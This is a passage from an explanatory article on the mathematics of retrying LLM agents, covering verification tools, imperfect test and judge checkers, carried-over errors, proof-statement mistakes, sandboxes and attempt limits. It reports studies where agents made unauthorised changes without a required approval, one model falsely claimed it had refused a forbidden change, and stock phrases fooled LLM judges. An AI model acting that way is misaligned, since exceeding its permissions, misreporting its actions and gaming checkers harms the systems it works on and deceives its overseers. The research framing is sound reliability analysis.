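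The tool looked only 2 to 10 tokens ahead. One five-token check with Mistral-7B produced about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours. The tool also drops unlikely tokens. If it keeps 80 percent of the probability at each of five steps, it follows only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the total to the end. The calculated chance of an event is therefore a lower bound, and the true chance may be much higher.

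*BEAVER* also gives an upper bound on p, by counting all unexplored text as if it would pass. The mean wait then lies between 1 divided by the upper bound and 1 divided by the lower bound. In a test with 300 prompts, the average bounds on the chance that the model Qwen3-4B gave a non-toxic reply were 0.684 and 0.908. For a prompt with these bounds, retrying until the reply is non-toxic would take between 1.1 and 1.5 attempts on average, and three attempts would give at least a 95 percent chance of success. An upper bound can also show that retrying is a bad plan. If p is at most 0.001, for example, the mean wait is at least 1,000 attempts.

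These calculations took about two minutes per prompt, for replies of at most 32 tokens. They require access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and they hold only for sampling at temperature 1. They may also be inconclusive. For 143 of 300 prompts in a test on insecure code, *BEAVER* could not determine whether Qwen3-4B's chance of an acceptable reply was above or below 90 percent.

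*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a second tool, which handles longer sequences of decisions by removing the randomness of sampling. A language model chooses each move in a small simulated world. It is given only the current situation, and a fixed random seed makes it give the same answer whenever that situation recurs. The tool queries the model for a move in every situation that can arise, then calculates exact probabilities for the whole task.

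In one of these worlds, an agent crosses a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid with holes, and often slips sideways. Four of the five language models had a 96 to 98 percent chance of eventually falling into the water, compared with 18 percent for a program trained specifically for such tasks. The fifth model never fell in, but its chance of success was exactly zero because it could reach only four squares and the goal was six moves from the start.

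The probabilities in this test come from the ice, not from the model. The model might choose other moves with other seeds, so the results do not show whether sampling the model again would help. The method also excludes agents that remember earlier steps.

Monitoring an agent while it works does not yet fill the gap. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that the guarantees of such monitoring cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

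For a whole patch, developers therefore still have to estimate p by sampling. Suppose a developer tries a recurring task 1,000 times in advance and 20 attempts pass. The developer can then be 95 percent confident that p is at least 0.013. If it is, 229 attempts are enough for a 95 percent chance of success, provided the model, prompt and files stay the same. That is more than the 149 attempts needed if p were exactly 0.02, because it allows for the possibility that the test runs were lucky.

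## Checking errors and failures that cannot be undone

Estimates of the wait for a correct patch assume that the test accepts every correct patch and nothing else, and that a failed attempt does no lasting harm. If either assumption is false, a retry loop that stops with probability one can still stop on a wrong answer.

Suppose an attempt at the patch can end in four ways. With probability a, the agent writes a correct patch and the test accepts it. With probability b, it writes a wrong patch and the test accepts it. With probability c, it does damage that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of the files. Otherwise the test rejects the patch, and the loop restores the files and tries again.

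Write x for the probability that the loop ends with a correct patch. Either the first attempt achieves this, or the loop returns to its starting point with probability 1 − a − b − c. So

x = a + (1 − a − b − c)x

and therefore

x = a / (a + b + c)

If a = 0.02, b = 0.001 and c = 0.002, the loop ends with a correct patch 87 percent of the time, a wrong patch 4 percent and damage 9 percent. On a harder task, a might be only 0.0002 while b and c stay the same. The loop then ends with a correct patch 6 percent of the time, a wrong patch 31 percent and damage 63 percent.

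These figures already allow for unlimited retries, so more retries cannot improve them. The loop does not meet Katoen's criterion for almost surely reaching the goal, because it cannot get from a wrongly accepted patch or lost files to a correct patch.

Wrongly rejecting correct patches can also lower the chance of ending with one. If b and c are zero, a test that rejects half of the correct patches only doubles the average wait. In the example, the same test halves a to 0.01, which lowers the chance of ending with a correct patch from 87 to 77 percent.

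### Tests and judges that accept wrong answers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often a checker accepted wrong programs on two sets of short programming problems. The checker was the small set of tests supplied with each problem, and they used a much larger set to find out which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this because they used only whole numbers.

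Among accepted programs, a larger share of those written by weaker models were wrong. Even with unlimited retries, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

A simplified calculation for Llama 3.1 8B shows why. It assumes that the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On easy problems, which make up 58 percent of the total, the model is right 87 percent of the time, so a = 0.87 and b = 0.0325. Unlimited retries then end with a correct program 96 percent of the time. On hard problems, the model is right 13 percent of the time, so a = 0.13 and b = 0.2175, and unlimited retries end with a correct program 37 percent of the time.

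A single rejection raises the probability that the problem is hard from 42 to 83 percent. Most retries therefore go to problems where the next accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number was at most 5 for all four models they compared.

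If a, b and c are known, the number of attempts gives no information about whether the accepted answer is correct. If the difficulty is unknown, an answer accepted after many attempts is less likely to be correct. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are like the ordinary patch and half are like the harder one. A patch accepted on the first attempt has a 91 percent chance of being correct, but one accepted on attempt 300 has only a 20 percent chance. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, the share of wrong answers was larger for problems that had needed more attempts.

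For a limit of N attempts and no damage, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of a correct result as

a / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)ᴺ)

The last factor is the chance that the checker accepts anything, and it tends to 1 as N grows. The ceiling a / (a + b) does not depend on N or on the order in which a developer attempts several problems. In simulations by Meir and colleagues, a checker that accepted 25 percent of wrong answers limited a small Llama model to 90 percent of a set of school mathematics problems and 63 percent of a set of academic questions. Reset and Discard reached these ceilings sooner but could not exceed them.

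Iyengar also found that the original tests accepted 31 percent of GPT-4o's wrong programs, compared with 1.5 percent for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models do worse, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent, about 3 percent of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong at these rates, compared with 12 percent of the weak model's.

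Language models that judge answers make many more such errors. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a judge picked at random from eight models accepted 93 percent of correct answers and 51 percent of wrong ones. Taking the majority vote of nine such calls raised these figures to 96 and 53 percent. The vote did not help because the models shared mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Extra calls raise the ceiling only if they multiply the acceptance rate for correct answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones. On a set of difficult science questions, nine calls did so, multiplying the rate for correct answers by 1.07 and the rate for wrong ones by 0.75.

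A stricter checker can reduce b, but it may also reduce a. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which gathers results from many studies, cites a scoring model that accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39 percent of correct ones. It also describes replies that fool a judge without answering the question. Single symbols or stock opening phrases made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 81 percent of the time on average. If a model has any chance of writing such a reply, a loop that uses this judge may stop on it.

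### Errors that carry over to later steps

A long task may need many accepted results in a row. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that keeps the first result the checker accepts at each step and builds the next step on it. If the checker rejects R attempts at the same step, the program gives up.

Let r be the largest probability that the checker rejects an attempt, and e the largest share of accepted results that are wrong, both measured at steps where everything before was correct. The probability that all N steps are accepted and correct is then at least

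[(1 − rᴿ)(1 − e)]ᴺ

More retries bring rᴿ closer to zero but leave e unchanged. In the worst case, the probability equals this bound, because a program may never repair an error it has accepted.

For the ordinary patch without damage, e is 0.001/0.021, or 4.8 percent. In a task with 20 such steps, there is only a 38 percent chance that all 20 results are correct, even with unlimited retries. For a 95 percent chance that all results are correct over 100 steps, e has to be below about 0.05 percent.

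If the checker is that accurate, the program can succeed with few retries. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical task of 100 steps with at most 12 attempts at each. If the checker rejects half of all attempts and e is 0.02 percent, the program completes every step correctly with probability above 95.6 percent and uses fewer than 200 attempts on average. The limit on attempts is useful after a mistake, because a wrong result may leave the next step with nothing the checker could accept. Without a limit, the program would then retry that step forever. The paper also reports experiments with eight models, but these do not test the bound.

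### Proof checkers

A sound proof checker accepts a proof only if it proves the formal statement, so b is zero relative to that statement. A loop that searches for a proof can therefore make any number of attempts without accepting an invalid one, though the statement may not mean what its author intended.

*Maestro* (2026) describes a system that proved 22 benchmark statements false using the proof checker Lean. One problem was to prove that f(1/2) is irrational for a certain function f. The Lean statement contained `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1)/2, and this made the statement false. Most of the 22 errors arose in translation into Lean, but at least one was already in the source paper.

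Other errors have similarly small causes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists missing brackets, omitted assumptions and typing errors copied from one publication to the next. Subtracting natural numbers in Lean can also cause errors, because the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

If the formal statement is false, no proof of it exists, and the loop never stops. If it is true but differs from the intended one, the loop may stop with a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Retrying cannot correct the error because every attempt shares it, as with a misread bug report.

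*AI4SLT* (2026), which reports on a large Lean project, calls the second case the most dangerous failure. In its three examples, however, the statements were false, and the agent kept leaving gaps in the proof and suggesting ever larger rewrites. Several rounds of AI review had missed the problem, and a person found it by constructing counterexamples. The paper recommends reviewing every statement before trying to prove it, and again if the proof keeps failing.

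### Damage that varies from run to run

If damage happened every time a model attempted a task, one test per task would be enough to find it. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested whether damage is that consistent, using 2,128 runs of nine models on 20 tasks in a simulated company. Each run started with a fresh database, and a program compared the database before and after to find forbidden changes.

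In one task, the agent needed a board's approval before changing an IT system. Seven models from six families made unauthorised changes, in 1 to 12 of every 16 runs depending on the model. No model caused damage in every run of any task. In the main group of 13 model-task pairs where damage occurred, a single run caused no damage 80 percent of the time. The figure was 57.5 percent in a separate group of five pairs, but that group was smaller than the study's own minimum.

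The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time, so these figures do not measure how common damage is in ordinary work.

A checker can also accept a run that did damage. Khurdi's released results include 58 damaging runs of the approval task. In 21 of them, the agent left the status of the planned change alone but altered other records, and all 21 passed the simulation's success test. Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs but said it had refused, so a judge reading only its reply would have called those runs safe.

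Agents may also fail to notice when their tools malfunction. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks and introduced a single fault into most trials. The agents treated the fault as a problem 91.3 percent of the time when the tool reported an error, but 58.8 percent of the time when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of comparable cases where nothing was wrong. In a test with two of the models, telling them to check every result made no significant difference.

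An agent that fails to notice a wrong value may base its answer on it. The risk is greatest in loops where the agent decides when the work is finished, such as Anthropic's version of the Ralph loop. Many agents in Kraishan's trials left their simulated environment in the right state despite a wrong value, but their reports to the user could still be wrong.

### Eventual success and eventual accident

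The argument for eventual success applies equally to accidents. If every call to a model causes an accident with at least some fixed probability above zero, whatever happened before, a system that keeps making calls will almost surely have one. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one accident in 100,000 calls is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

and the average number is 10.

A retry loop can avoid this outcome because it stops at the first accepted patch. For the ordinary patch, the chance of damage is 9 percent rather than 100 percent. But a company that keeps assigning such patches faces the same risk each time, and after 30 patches the probability of at least one loss is 93 percent.

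The argument that retries eventually succeed because the softmax gives every text a positive probability also applies to a command to delete the files. As with success, one accident proves that the accident rate c is above zero for that setup, but no number of clean runs proves that it is zero. For a 95 percent chance of no accident in 100,000 calls, c has to be below about 5 in 10 million. Showing this by testing, with 95 percent confidence, would take nearly 6 million calls without an accident.

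Van Glabbeek objects that retries may never succeed if the chance of success shrinks too fast. The same reasoning applies to accidents. If a developer's repairs and new safeguards keep lowering the risk fast enough, the system may run forever without an accident.

### Sandboxes, undo and attempt limits

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the environment where the agent can work without affecting anything outside. The loop can discard a damaged copy and start again, so damage counts as an ordinary failed attempt and c falls to zero. For the ordinary patch, this raises the chance of a correct result from 87 to 95 percent. A sandbox may also lower a, for example if it blocks a website the agent needs.

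Undoing an action reduces c only if someone notices the damage and can reverse it. A backup can restore deleted records but cannot recall a sent email. Khurdi points out that resetting a record does not supply an approval that the agent never obtained. Actions that cannot be undone need a check before they happen, and Khurdi recommends one in every run because earlier tests may have missed the danger.

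An attempt limit leaves a, b and c unchanged and reduces the number of chances for each outcome. The table shows the effects on the harder task, where a = 0.0002, b = 0.001 and c = 0.002:

| Protection | Correct patch | Wrong patch accepted | Damage | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 31% | 63% | 0% |
| Undo that repairs 90% of damage | 14% | 71% | 14% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 17% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
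| Limit of 100 attempts | 2% | 9% | 17% | 73% |
| Sandbox and limit of 100 attempts | 2% | 9% | 0% | 89% |

The sandbox alone makes a wrong patch much more likely, because the loop now keeps running long enough for one to pass the test. Adding the limit prevents most of these errors, but the loop then usually produces no patch. On the ordinary task, a limit of 100 without a sandbox lowers the chance of a correct patch from 87 to 78 percent.

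With a limit, the loop always stops as long as each attempt does, regardless of the probabilities. But it no longer almost surely accepts a patch or does damage, because n attempts end with neither with probability (1 − a − b − c)ⁿ, which is above zero. The limit also has to cover the whole system. If another program restarts the loop whenever it reaches the limit, the number of attempts is unlimited again, and so is the number of chances for a wrong acceptance or an accident.
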